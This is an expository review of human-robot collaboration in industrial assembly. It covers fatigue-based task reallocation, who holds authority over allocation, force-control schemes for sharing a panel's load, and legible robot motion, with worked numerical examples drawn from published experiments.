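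Tasks can be allocated once, before work starts, or reallocated as it proceeds. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a system that begins with an assignment chosen to finish the work quickly, then estimates fatigue from the worker's movements. It moves steps to the robot when fatigue passes a limit and returns them when the worker has recovered. Other systems recalculate the allocation after every item the worker picks or at the end of each job cycle, partly because the heavier optimization methods are too slow to run continuously.

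Frequent updates can also make the partner hard to work with. If the fatigue estimate hovers around 0.4, the bracket box could switch between the worker and the arm with every panel. An engineer can prevent this by moving the step to the arm when the estimate reaches 0.5 and returning it to the worker only when the estimate falls below 0.3.

The worker needs to know about the change before reaching for the box, because otherwise both partners may reach for it. A light on the shelf would be enough at that moment. At the next break, the worker should also be able to find out that a fatigue estimate caused the change, what the estimate was based on and how to object. Lagomarsino and colleagues argue that future allocation systems should justify their decisions and adapt to feedback. They also describe a system that lets workers reject tasks through an augmented-reality display and becomes less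 likely to give a worker a task that they have repeatedly rejected.

### A preference is weaker than a right

In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) let the person do any step and have the robot adapt. A camera tracks which objects the person is handling. The robot scores each step by multiplying several factors, then takes the step with the lowest score above zero. A factor of zero blocks a step, for example because the robot can't do it, an earlier step hasn't been done, or the person is using one of the objects. Merlo and colleagues chose multiplication over a weighted sum because it has no weights to tune and makes each factor's effect easier to follow.

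A language model turns spoken wishes into one of these factors. The factor multiplies the robot's cost for a step by 100 if the person wants to do the step, and by 1/100 if they want the robot to do it. Another factor raises the cost of objects close to the person's hand, so the robot tends to work further away.

The formula gives the person less authority than it may seem to. Suppose someone says they will put away the screwdriver themselves. The factor of 100 makes the robot prefer other steps but doesn't block this one, so the robot will take it if nothing else is available and the person hasn't started. If the person does the step wrongly, a further factor of 0.001 brings the cost down to 0.1, below that of an equally distant step nobody has mentioned. The robot would then probably redo the step the person had claimed. If the language model returns an invalid value, the system resets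 all preferences to neutral, and the person would need to know that their stated preference no longer applied.

These are reasonable choices for light assembly, where a mistake with a screwdriver is easy to correct. They would suit the panel job less well, because the worker may have a reason for a placement that looks wrong on camera. Replacing the factor of 100 with zero would turn the preference into a right, but a forgotten claim could then hold up the job. Fourteen people took part in the main experiment, and Merlo and colleagues report that this kind of allocation did not increase perceived workload.

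### When the robot does the scheduling

The best-known experiment on this question is by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each of 24 participants worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to fetch and assemble eight Lego kits. The robot could only fetch. Every participant tried three arrangements in varying order: allocating all the work themselves, choosing only their own tasks, and letting the robot allocate everything.

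Three partners could fetch and two could build, so there were nearly 1.7 million ways to allocate the 16 subtasks, even before ordering them. Participants who allocated every subtask had to write their choices on a blank sheet of paper, while the robot used a fast scheduling algorithm.

| Who allocated the work | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
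| Participant for own tasks, robot for the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Letting the robot allocate tasks saved almost six minutes in total, nearly five from planning and about one from faster assembly. A plant that runs the same job all week plans it once, so only the assembly saving would recur. Participants also made each kind of allocation only once and might have become quicker. Practice made assembly 66 seconds faster in the third trial than in the first, slightly more than the 62 seconds gained by letting the robot allocate. The order of the trials varied, so practice doesn't account for the robot's advantage.

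Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated the tasks alone, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer sharing the allocation. Some participants objected to the robot deciding alone, and one wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it when they became bored or overwhelmed, an option the experiment didn't include.

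People who could choose tasks gave themselves more work than the robot would have, by 11% when they allocated everything and 12% when they chose only their own tasks. In a second experiment, a human replaced the robot and worked at the same slow pace. Participants who chose their own tasks then took on about 11% less work than under automatic allocation, so speed alone can't explain why people did more themselves with a robot partner. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, perhaps more so when working with a robot.

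They recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The robot decided the order of tasks in all three arrangements, and only the right to assign work changed. The participants were mostly students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session. They did not risk losing their jobs to a robot and were not accountable for mistakes in the Lego model.

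People can prefer a robot that takes the initiative even when it doesn't save them time. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* by Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), 18 people built a seven-layer tower of coloured blocks from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped on request, or with one that brought blocks and pointed out errors unasked. Help from the robot made the task take longer, yet 67% preferred the robot that acted unasked and 78% found it the most useful. Preference and speed are evidently separate results, so a manager shouldn't infer one from the other.

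In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), the robot assigns work to people. Twenty participants, in pairs, solved Sudoku puzzles while a nursing robot collected medicines. When the robot failed, it picked one member of the pair to interrupt their puzzle and help. The task took less time when the robot chose adaptively than when the two people took turns. Taking turns is a weak baseline because it ignores how busy each person is. Letting the two people decide between themselves would have been a more interesting comparison.

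### Telling the robot and being read by it

A robot can also allocate work by interpreting what people do, without waiting for a command. *Grip-that-there* (Mahadevan, Sousa and colleagues, 2021) compared four explicit and four implicit techniques for allocating tasks in a virtual-reality simulation. Sixteen people, mostly researchers in human-computer interaction, stacked blocks with a simulated robot arm. They could place only the yellow blocks and the arm only the black ones, but the arm had no information about this rule and wasted time if it reached for a yellow block.

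With the explicit techniques, people called out a block's number, used a menu, pushed a block towards the robot or moved it into a marked zone. With the implicit ones, the robot chose blocks near its gripper or its base, or avoided areas where the person had been looking or working. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each technique, which gave 64 comparisons between explicit and implicit techniques. Explicit techniques scored higher for the feeling of control in 47 comparisons, and implicit ones in 9. For working in parallel, implicit techniques scored higher in 32 and explicit ones in 20. The second difference was only just statistically significant, and both results come from the same 16 people.

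Explicit commands weren't always slow. The menu took longest and was the least popular technique, but voice commands did well, and 11 of the 16 participants ranked them first. But voice had an unfair advantage because a hidden experimenter listened and pressed the right key, so there were no speech recognition errors. Recognizing commands in a noisy factory would be much harder. The robot reached for more wrong blocks with the implicit techniques, and Mahadevan and colleagues conclude that these techniques need to be combined with explicit controls.

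With the gaze technique, looking at an area told the robot to stay out of it, and one participant checked on the robot's progress less often for fear of giving it a wrong instruction by accident. Workers should be able to watch the arm or slide their hands along the panel for a better hold without commanding the robot. If every glance or change of grip can reassign a step between worker and robot, workers must either behave unnaturally or unknowingly give up some of their right to assign work.

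### A refusal and a hidden allocation

Those who favour more authority for robots can point to the time saved and the preferences in Gombolay and colleagues' experiment. The opposing argument is that fairness requires a worker who has to answer for the outcome to keep the decision, even if the robot would decide faster. Some evidence about preferences also supports this side. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, cites research in which people were open to working with robots but preferred a remotely operated one to an autonomous humanoid.

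Suppose the worker has driven two screws and tells the arm to release the panel. The worker's forearm hides one screw from the arm's camera, so the arm detects only the other and keeps holding the panel. The argument for robot authority depends on the robot having at least as much information as the worker, and here it has less. But the arm can't distinguish this case from one in which the worker has forgotten the second screw, where holding on stops the panel from falling on them.

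The robot should therefore keep holding and show that it has detected only one screw. The worker can move their forearm, which takes a second, or overrule the refusal with a deliberate action such as holding down a pedal. If they overrule it after seeing the reason, it is fair to hold them answerable for the release, so in this case the worker should have the final decision.

That argument doesn't extend to safety functions. If a supervisor tells the arm to exceed its speed limit to make up for lost time, the arm should reject the command, and nobody at the workstation should be able to override the rejection, because a worker under pressure might accept a risk that a bystander hasn't agreed to. The arm's plan should also never block certain commands, such as the command to back off. If the panel has trapped the worker's hand, the arm will keep pressing on it until it backs off.

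In a harder case from the bracket example, the fatigue estimate rises in the afternoon and the arm starts fetching the boxes. It brings brackets of the wrong length, the worker fits them, and a panel later comes loose. The job record shows that the worker fitted the panel, but not that a formula had reassigned to the arm the step in which the worker would have checked the label. Even if nothing goes wrong, the three steps now take 15 seconds longer, and a report that lists only panels per worker will make it look as if the worker has slowed down.

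This makes someone responsible for a result they couldn't foresee or change. Moniz warns that people's capacity to intervene can shrink as systems gain more and more complex interfaces, and sees assigning responsibility as a new problem that needs study. The worker can fairly be held responsible for the allocation only if they knew about it, could reject it and had time to do so. If the allocation changed without notice, the first condition isn't met, so the worker can't fairly be held responsible.

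The inputs can be far more obscure than a fatigue estimate. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) propose a robot that considers the worker's motivation and aggression, each on a three-step scale, along with distance and the tasks in progress. They tested it only in simulation. In a real plant, a worker could hardly contest a decision based on a low motivation score they had never seen, and might be uncomfortable asking to see it.

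Merlo and colleagues object to requiring the worker to approve every allocation, because constant confirmation interrupts the work and becomes tedious. The requirement would nominally satisfy the fairness argument, but it could also worsen the problem of blame. A worker who taps "accept" two hundred times a shift will stop reading the allocations, and the record will still list each one as the worker's decision.

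A better arrangement would let the robot assign the work by default, announce each change before it takes effect, and let the worker reject a step without giving a reason. This keeps most of the time saving, since the worker has to act only when they disagree. Some of Gombolay and colleagues' participants asked for a similar override. Workers must be able to reject steps without penalty, though. If every rejection lowers a productivity score, they will learn not to do it.

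Some task allocations will change too quickly for anyone to review. The people who chose the formula should be responsible for those changes, including whoever decided to treat full fatigue as equivalent to 50 seconds. They can be held responsible only if the job record includes the fatigue estimate, the rule that reassigned the step and when the worker was told.

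## Sharing control through physical contact

The authority table gives the worker the final decision on where the panel goes. But once both partners hold the panel, it moves according to the sum of the forces on it. If the worker pushes towards the arm with 20 newtons and the arm pushes back with 20, the panel stays where it is and the two forces squeeze it. The worker's actual control over the panel therefore depends on how the arm responds to a push, which an engineer sets in the force controller.

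### How the arm responds to a push

Under impedance control, the arm follows the law

M·a + D·v + K·(x − x_d) = F_h,

where x is the arm's position, x_d is the position its plan calls for, v and a are its velocity and acceleration, and F_h is the person's force. M, D and K are the virtual mass, damping and stiffness. In words, part of the push accelerates the arm, part overcomes a resistance that grows with speed, and the rest stretches an imaginary spring between the arm and its planned position.

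When the arm comes to rest under a steady push, v and a are zero, so x − x_d = F_h / K. The 12 newtons in the table are the change in load when the worker slides their hands along the panel.

| Stiffness K | Shift from a 20 N push | Shift from a 12 N change of grip |
|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m | 4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 100 N/m | 20 cm | 12 cm |

At a stiffness of 500 N/m, the arm leads, because the worker's push moves the panel only slightly away from the arm's plan. At 100 N/m, the same push moves the panel 20 cm, and the worker leads. In *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration*, Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023) set roles this way for people sawing wood with a robot arm, with zero stiffness along the saw when the person led and high stiffness when the robot led.

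The softer arm also shifts by 12 cm when the worker is only adjusting their grip. Because adjusting the grip pushes the arm vertically and the worker steers mostly horizontally, an engineer can keep the arm stiff vertically and soft horizontally.

Another drawback of the spring is that the worker has to keep pushing with 20 newtons to hold the panel 4 cm away from the arm's plan at 500 N/m. Controllers for shared work therefore often set the stiffness to zero. Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023) did this in their simulations for *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*. The arm then stays where the worker leaves it, and a steady push produces a steady speed of F_h / D. With their damping of 25 newton-seconds per metre, 20 newtons would eventually move the arm at 0.8 m/s, more than three times the 250 mm/s limit in the panel example. A controller can also make the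 correction last by letting the push change x_d itself.

Mass and damping determine how soon the worker notices any of this. Liu, Tong and Zhang (2025), in *DTRT*, gave a small industrial arm a virtual mass of 10 kg, a damping of 100 and a stiffness of 200 N/m. A 20-newton push would eventually move such an arm 10 cm, but only about 5 cm in the 0.4 seconds the panel takes to cover the last 10 cm to the frame.

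### Fixed roles and blended commands

The simplest arrangement fixes the roles for the whole task. A robot that follows measures the force between the partners and moves to reduce it, so the worker feels a light load but has to plan the whole route. A robot that leads measures how far it has strayed from its planned path and corrects the error, so the worker feels a firm pull. According to *A Sensorimotor Reinforcement Learning Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghadirzadeh, Bütepage and colleagues, 2016), studies traditionally fixed the roles and mostly made the robot follow. Fixed roles are easy to learn, but they leave one partner's knowledge unused. For example, a robot that follows will not keep the panel away from a shelf that only its camera can see.

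Blending uses both partners' commands at once:

u = α·u_robot + (1 − α)·u_person.

Here u is the command the arm carries out, u_robot comes from its own plan, and u_person is the command it infers from the person's force. The robot's weight α runs from 0 to 1, and the worker feels more resistance as it rises. The formula doesn't specify what α should be. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues raise the same objection to an early scheme that averaged a leading and a following action. In their own experiment, a person and a robot moved a ball to a target on a plank they both held. The robot learned to minimize a single cost function combining the ball's distance from the target, the ball's speed and the force between the partners, with no separate weight for the robot's role.

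Averaging fails when a bad route lies between two good ones. Suppose the arm plans to carry the panel 30 cm to the left of a pillar's centre, while the worker wants to carry it 30 cm to the right. The blended path lies 30 − 60α cm to the right of the centre, so at α = 0.5 the panel heads straight for the pillar. If the panel must stay at least 20 cm from the centre to clear the pillar, every α between 1/6 and 5/6 leads to a collision.

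A controller could choose one route, but it would first have to detect that the partners' routes differ. Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation*, instead change the robot's plan. If the person pushes in a direction more than 30 degrees from the expected one, and the force differs enough from the robot's estimate, the robot assumes that the person is avoiding an obstacle it can't detect and adds imaginary obstacles on the side the person is pushing away from. Once both partners plan to pass on the right, averaging their commands does no harm, but the new plan has to be ready before the panel reaches the pillar.

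### A weight that depends on surprise

Zheng and colleagues set the robot's weight according to how well it predicted the person:

α = 1 − min(1, e/δ),

where e is the difference between the force the robot expected from the person and the force it measured, and δ is a threshold. The robot expects the person to supply half the force its plan needs. If they do, α is 1 and the robot leads. As the difference grows, the robot gives more weight to the person's force and adds its own in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues call α "trust", but it measures the robot's prediction error and has nothing to do with how the person feels.

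They compared this controller with one that followed its own plan regardless of the person, in 100 random arrangements of start, goal and obstacles. Some of the obstacles were simulated.

| Result | Robot ignores the person | Robot adapts and can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 51% | 88% |
| Person's peak force, on average | 63 N | 54 N |
| Time the person pushed with over 30 N | 5.9 s | 2.3 s |

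A robot that ignores its partner is a weak baseline, so the table gives little evidence of how the method compares with other ways of adapting. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how many people took part. Even so, people had to resist the adaptive robot for less than half as long, which matters to someone who is already holding something.

Yielding caused a collision in another of their tests. Only the robot had information about a simulated wall, and it helped when the person pushed the load towards the wall. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a stop, which brakes the load when α is below 0.5 and the load is approaching an obstacle less than 15 cm away. The person feels the arm resist and can tell that something is wrong with the route. Lagomarsino and colleagues' review suggests more generally that the partner with the more informative and reliable input should lead. By that principle,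 the worker should lead at the pillar and the robot at the wall.

### Roles that follow the person's force

A robot can also adjust its role continuously from the measured force, without comparing that force with a prediction. Li and colleagues at A*STAR, a Singapore research agency, developed such a controller in 2015. Asia Research News reported that it senses whether the person wants to lead or follow. According to *Continuous adaptation makes for more natural interactions between robots and humans* (2015), it performed better than fixed roles in a range of tasks, but the team had not yet tried it in a real-world application.

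In *The role of roles*, Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012) tested a similar idea on a full-sized table. They first worked out which forces the partners can share. Either partner can push or pull the table along the line between them, but moving it sideways or turning it takes both. The panel has the same limits. The arm could supply all the force that moves the panel lengthwise, but if each partner acts as a simple support, the worker still carries the weight at their end whatever the role.

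The robot's share of the lengthwise force started at zero. It rose while the person pushed in the expected direction or hardly pushed at all, and fell when they pushed the other way. With the published settings, the share would rise from zero to 100% in 10 seconds if the person relaxed, and a 20-newton push in the opposite direction would bring it back to zero in 2.5 seconds. The push acts on the table immediately, but a load moving at 250 mm/s would travel more than 60 cm before the robot's share reached zero.

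In the experiment, 18 people moved a 44 kg table on casters through a cluttered lab, using one hand and without talking. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One always supplied half the force, another varied its share continuously, and a third switched between supplying none, half and all of it.

People finished fastest and used the least force with the continuous version. They had to push hardest with the stepwise version, which wasn't significantly faster than the constant one. But the partners worked against each other least with the stepwise version, and people felt more in control of the table than with the continuous one. People also found the stepwise version less comfortable than either alternative and less predictable than the constant one. Mörtl and colleagues conclude that people preferred the constant role overall.

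Adaptation may not fully explain the continuous version's speed. Its share was close to the maximum most of the time, so it pushed harder than the constant robot, which was limited to half. A constant robot that supplied all the force would have been a useful fourth condition. But the stepwise robot also pushed harder than the constant one without saving significant time, so smoothness probably helped too.

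### Roles as the solution to a game

A differential game is a mathematical model of players who continuously influence the same system, each trying to minimize their own objective function. For the panel, each partner's function combines the distance from their target with the effort they make. The robot measures motion and force but must estimate the worker's target and how much weight the worker gives to effort. It then computes its own force from both functions.

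In a non-cooperative game, each partner does the best they can given what the other does. Liu and colleagues classify Li and colleagues' 2019 work as non-cooperative. Franceschi and colleagues describe one framework with an observer, a component that estimates the other partner's control law so that the robot can respond to different kinds of behaviour.

In a cooperative game, the partners minimize a weighted sum of their costs. If both care equally about position, the weighting gives them a common target:

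x_shared = α·x_robot + (1 − α)·x_person.

Franceschi and colleagues simulated a person who wanted to reach 1 m and a robot that wanted to reach 0.5 m. With equal weights, the common target was 0.75 m. In the cooperative game, both partners' effort dropped to zero when they reached it. In the non-cooperative game, they kept pushing against each other after the motion had stopped, which a worker would feel as constant resistance. Franceschi and colleagues recommend the cooperative version when the robot should assist and the non-cooperative one when it should lead.

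The effort drops to zero only if the person accepts the compromise. If the frame is at 1 m, the worker can't settle for 0.75 m and will keep pushing. The common target is also an average, so it can steer the robot into the same pillar as a blended command would. In preliminary tests with a trained person, Franceschi and colleagues told the robot the person's target in advance. This tests the controller fairly, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out the person's target.

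### Predicting where the person is going

DTRT, the method by Liu and colleagues, tries to supply the missing prediction. It uses two transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One learned from 40 recordings of free movement, and the other from 60 recordings of people guiding the arm around obstacles, including the forces they used. A cooperative game then combines the two predicted paths. The person's weight depends on their force F in newtons:

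1 − α = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3F)).

| Person's force | Person's weight | Robot's weight α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 N | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 12 N | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 N | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Liu and colleagues describe the robot as the leader when the person applies almost no force, but the formula never gives it more than half the weight. The robot might still lead in practice if the path it predicts for the person matches its own. A more serious problem for the panel is that the weights depend only on the size of the force. The 12 newtons from a change of grip would give the worker 97% of the weight whether or not they wanted it, and a helpful push counts the same as an opposing one.

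Liu and colleagues tested DTRT on a robot arm with an obstacle it couldn't avoid by itself. While a person guided the arm, the direction of its force was within 90 degrees of theirs 61.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% and 32.8% for two earlier methods. The arm still failed to help nearly two-fifths of the time. In another test, a person and the arm carried a plastic sheet towards one target until the person changed their mind and steered the sheet to another. The arm's assistance increased after the change. The paper doesn't report how many people took part in either test.

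The average prediction error on the guided movements was only 0.26 mm, but this does not mean the robot could predict where people were going to within a millimetre. On a separate set of 100,000 trajectories, without any force data, DTRT predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. Its most likely prediction ended an average of 38 mm from the true position, compared with 50 mm for the best earlier method. An error of 38 mm may be small enough for choosing a side of the pillar, but not for lining up screw holes. Liu and colleagues attribute the large errors partly to the data's low sampling rate.

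### When both partners adapt

Suppose the worker's end of the panel is 4 cm too low. The worker raises it by 4 cm while the arm lowers its own end by 4 cm, and now the panel slopes the other way. If each partner corrects a fraction g of the difference they last observed, then

new difference = (1 − 2g) × old difference.

If both partners correct a fraction g of the difference between them at each step, they meet in the middle at g = 0.5. At g = 1 they keep swapping places, and at g = 1.2 the difference grows by 40% each step. A single partner correcting by 1.2 would overshoot by a fifth and soon settle, so behaviour that is stable in one partner can become unstable when both do it. Mörtl and colleagues cite a similar warning from earlier research, that blending a stable leading controller with a stable following one doesn't guarantee a stable result. They also note that people sometimes push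 back and forth to negotiate, so a controller shouldn't suppress every oscillation.

The usual remedy is to make the partners adapt at different rates. If the worker corrects the whole difference and the arm corrects only a fifth of it, the panel overshoots by a fifth of it and then settles. Mörtl and colleagues' robot took on force slowly and gave it up quickly. Their stepwise version also switched roles only after a clear change in the person's behaviour, not after small fluctuations. Bütepage and Kragic's case for equal roles looks weaker here, and Mörtl and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred one partner to be more dominant.

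People also need time to adapt when a robot changes mode. In Vianello and colleagues' experiment, 16 people sawed with a robot arm that led, followed or took turns pulling. They knew the arm would change mode, but not when or to which mode. After a change, they needed an average of 7 to 17 round trips of the saw to settle. That took about 14 to 34 seconds, at roughly two seconds per round trip, and a panel lift could be over by then.

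People took longest to adjust when the robot took over the lead, and they rated this change as challenging. They adjusted sooner when a leading robot suddenly became a follower, but their first strokes were short. Vianello and colleagues think the participants had become used to the robot's help and didn't take over quickly enough. The adjustment times may not apply to factory work, because sawing is repetitive and the participants came from a university. Small, smooth changes may also need less adjustment, since Mörtl and colleagues' participants were fastest with a robot whose share changed continuously.

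### Mistaking a brace for a command

Suppose the worker's heel catches on a pallet and they pull on the panel to keep their balance. If the arm holds firm, they have something to hold on to, but if it treats the pull as a command, it moves the panel towards them as they fall. A deliberate pull to keep the panel away from a passing colleague would produce much the same force at the robot's wrist.

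Zheng and colleagues' formula shows how badly this might go. Suppose the robot plans to push towards the frame with 10 newtons and expects another 10 from the worker, who instead pulls the other way with 10. The prediction error is 20 newtons. With a threshold of 25 newtons, α drops to 0.2, and the robot's force becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 newtons. The arm now pulls the panel towards the worker too. The obstacle stop would help only if a known obstacle was close.

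The panel can also catch on the frame and produce a false command. Mörtl and colleagues' robot estimates the person's force by subtracting its own force from the total needed for the observed motion. This method works for only one unknown force, so it would count resistance from the frame as force from the person.

Skin sensors that detect muscle activity can distinguish the person's effort from such outside forces. Vianello and colleagues used them in the turn-taking mode, where the arm became softer as the person's shoulder muscles tensed. But people also tense their muscles when they brace, so the same rule would soften the arm when a stumbling worker needed support. In the experiment, people may have stiffened after some role changes without pushing harder, although not all of the differences were statistically significant.

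A controller could wait to see whether the force persists. At 250 mm/s, the arm travels 7.5 cm during a 0.3-second wait, which is acceptable in the middle of the room but not close to the frame. *Human Robot Cooperative Object Manipulation with Contact Changes* describes a robot that defers to the person while their intention is unclear and leads the task once it has inferred that intention. Deferring makes sense for the choice of route, but an arm that carries half a panel shouldn't stop resisting at the first unexpected pull. A better default would be to slow down, keep supporting the load and yield further only after a deliberate signal, such as pressing a pedal. The arm should still back off without a signal if the panel has trapped someone's hand.

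### Whether the worker can tell who leads

When roles change smoothly, the worker often can't tell who is leading. Mörtl and colleagues report that people mostly didn't consciously notice the continuous changes. A worker could test the arm with a 5-newton nudge, which moves it 1 cm at a stiffness of 500 N/m and 5 cm at 100 N/m. But under DTRT's formula, the nudge cuts the robot's control weight from 0.5 to 0.18, so the worker can't check who leads without taking some control from the robot.

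People can feel a robot's role change when it happens in steps. Mörtl and colleagues found that participants worked against the stepwise robot less, and suggest this was because its behaviour was easier to observe, which reduced the need to negotiate by pushing back and forth. They recommend stepwise changes for training, where a learner has to notice what the robot is doing, and continuous changes when speed and low effort matter most. They think a constant role could be better for elderly people or children, who may value comfort and trust more.

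The discomfort may come from the sudden change in force rather than from knowing about the change. If so, an engineer could keep the force smooth and announce the new role separately. Lagomarsino and colleagues list motion cues, haptic guidance and graphical interfaces as ways for a robot to communicate its state. A worker watching the edge of the panel would probably miss a message on a screen but could feel a short vibration through the gripper. Neither Mörtl and colleagues nor Vianello and colleagues tested such a signal, or whether people intervene better when they know the current weight.

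The worker needs to know whether the panel will move if they push it, not the exact value of α. The arm could lead while the partners carry the panel across the room, let the worker lead during the alignment, and hold still while the worker drives the screws. It could change roles only when the panel is at rest, and signal each change beforehand with a vibration, so that the worker never has to work out who is leading while the panel is moving toward their fingers.

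## Showing what the robot will do next

The worker can learn from a vibration in the gripper that the lead is about to change, but not where the arm will go. The arm's movement can show where it is heading if an engineer plans the movement with an observer in mind. Lights, sounds and displays can also show this, as long as they are still correct when the worker acts on them.

### Motion that reveals the goal

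In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found that legibility and predictability can conflict. A legible movement reveals its goal early, while a predictable one matches what people expect once they know the goal. If there is only one possible target, a direct reach is both. If two targets lie close together, the direct paths to them look much alike at first, so the most predictable motion isn't very legible.

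Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a goal becomes less probable the further the robot goes out of its way to reach it:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)]).

P(G) is how probable goal G seemed beforehand, and C is the cost of the path so far. V_G(now) and V_G(start) are the lowest costs of reaching G from the current position and from the start. The term in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of the whole trip, compared with the lowest-cost route from the start, if G is the goal. Each unit of extra cost makes G about 2.7 times less probable.

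The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the movement and gives early moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt,

where T is the duration of the movement. Two papers that deal with people's corrections to robots, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), still use this score, with path length as the cost.

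Suppose the arm fetches brackets from one of two bins, both 60 cm in front of the gripper. The long brackets are 15 cm to the left and the short ones 15 cm to the right. Both bins seem equally likely at first, and every 5 cm of path adds a penalty of one unit. The arm has to fetch a short bracket and moves at 250 mm/s. It can go straight to the right-hand bin, or move diagonally to a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward, and then straight ahead.

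| | Straight path | Slight detour |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 61.8 cm | 65 cm |
| Probability of the right-hand bin after 0.5 s | 59% | 70% |
| After 1 s | 72% | 88% |
| After 1.5 s | 87% | 93% |
| Arrival | 2.47 s | 2.60 s |
| Legibility score | 0.68 | 0.78 |

With the detour, the probability reaches 80% after 0.75 seconds instead of 1.27. The worker gains half a second of warning, and the arm arrives 0.13 seconds later. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers a metre in half a second, so the warning could keep the worker from reaching into the same bin. But the movement is less predictable. For someone who already knows the goal, the model gives the detour only about half the probability of the straight path.

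These percentages depend on how sensitive the observer is to a detour. If 10 cm of path counts as one unit instead of five, the probabilities after one second fall to 61% and 73%. An engineer has to estimate that sensitivity, and it can differ between workers.

### Whether people read the motion as intended

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited online. The participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected, and others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

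On a score that rewarded quick, correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The type of movement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. For HERB, the two movements were already fairly similar, with computed legibility of 0.67 and 0.63.

HERB also exposed a problem with the model, because people did not find its direct reach more expected than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would move one joint at a time. The formula needs a cost that matches the observer's expectations, and these five observers did not share one. *SLOT-V* (2022) addresses this by learning the observer model from data, whereas earlier methods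 relied on engineers to write it by hand.

The formula also has no upper limit on exaggeration. In a simple case with two goals, the arm can keep raising its score by swinging ever wider. Dragan and Srinivasa propose limiting how inefficient the path can be, and they tested seven limits on the moving dot, with 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40, then stayed level up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal at 320 than at 40, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object. A worker who sees a real arm exaggerate this much may reasonably press stop.

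Some layouts limit the use of legible motion. With three bins in a row, the straight path to the middle one is already the most legible, because exaggerating the motion to either side would suggest a neighbouring bin. Near an obstacle, the optimization can move the arm closer to the obstacle than people expect to show which of two goals it is heading for. An arm that is carrying a panel with a worker can't exaggerate its motion without pulling the worker along. Legible motion is therefore better suited to fetching brackets than to carrying the panel.

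*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of score in reverse to hide a robot's goal from some observers. Its example path heads for a decoy before curving towards the true target. A path can mislead in much the same way by accident, for example when an arm swings left around a pillar to reach the right-hand bin.

Videos of a robot reaching don't include the worker's own task. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested legible motion in a physical collaboration and found that it improved performance, made the work more fluent, and increased trust and comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a study by the same research group in which people had to act on the goal they predicted for the robot. They preferred legible motion both to motion that merely avoided obstacles and to the most predictable motion. This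 is better evidence than the videos for tasks in which a person's next step depends on the robot's.

The idea also applies to the order of steps. If two assembly jobs share most of their parts, the arm can start by fetching a part that only one of them needs. The worker then learns which job is coming without the arm travelling any further.

### Lights, sounds and displayed paths

A separate signal leaves the arm free to take the efficient path. The options differ in what they can show and how far ahead.

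| Signal | What it can show | How far ahead | Difficulty for the worker at the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the arm or a shelf | That the arm is about to move, or which part it will fetch | Up to the next planned step | It must be in view, and the worker must know the code |
| Tone or spoken phrase | A start, a change of role or the name of the next step | A tone can come just before the movement; a phrase has to start a second or more earlier | Factory noise, or sounds from another robot |
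| Gaze, with a head or drawn eyes that turn to the target | The next object or place | Until the reach begins | The panel may hide it, and a head may turn only to aim a camera |
| Projection on the floor or bench | The planned path or the area the arm will cross | As far as the arm has planned | A body or the panel can block the beam, and a flat drawing shows height poorly |
| Augmented-reality headset | The arm's future positions in three dimensions | As far as the arm has planned | The drawing can cover what the worker needs to see, or be out of line with the real arm |

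Lagomarsino and colleagues compare vision, hearing and touch as channels for such signals. People react slightly faster to sound and touch, but vision can carry the most information at once and locates it most precisely. Touch needs little mental effort for a basic cue but may take some training. The researchers consider sights and sounds the most intuitive overall, because people interpret them all day. They base the comparison on general properties of the senses and don't report trials of particular displays, so it gives engineers a starting point.

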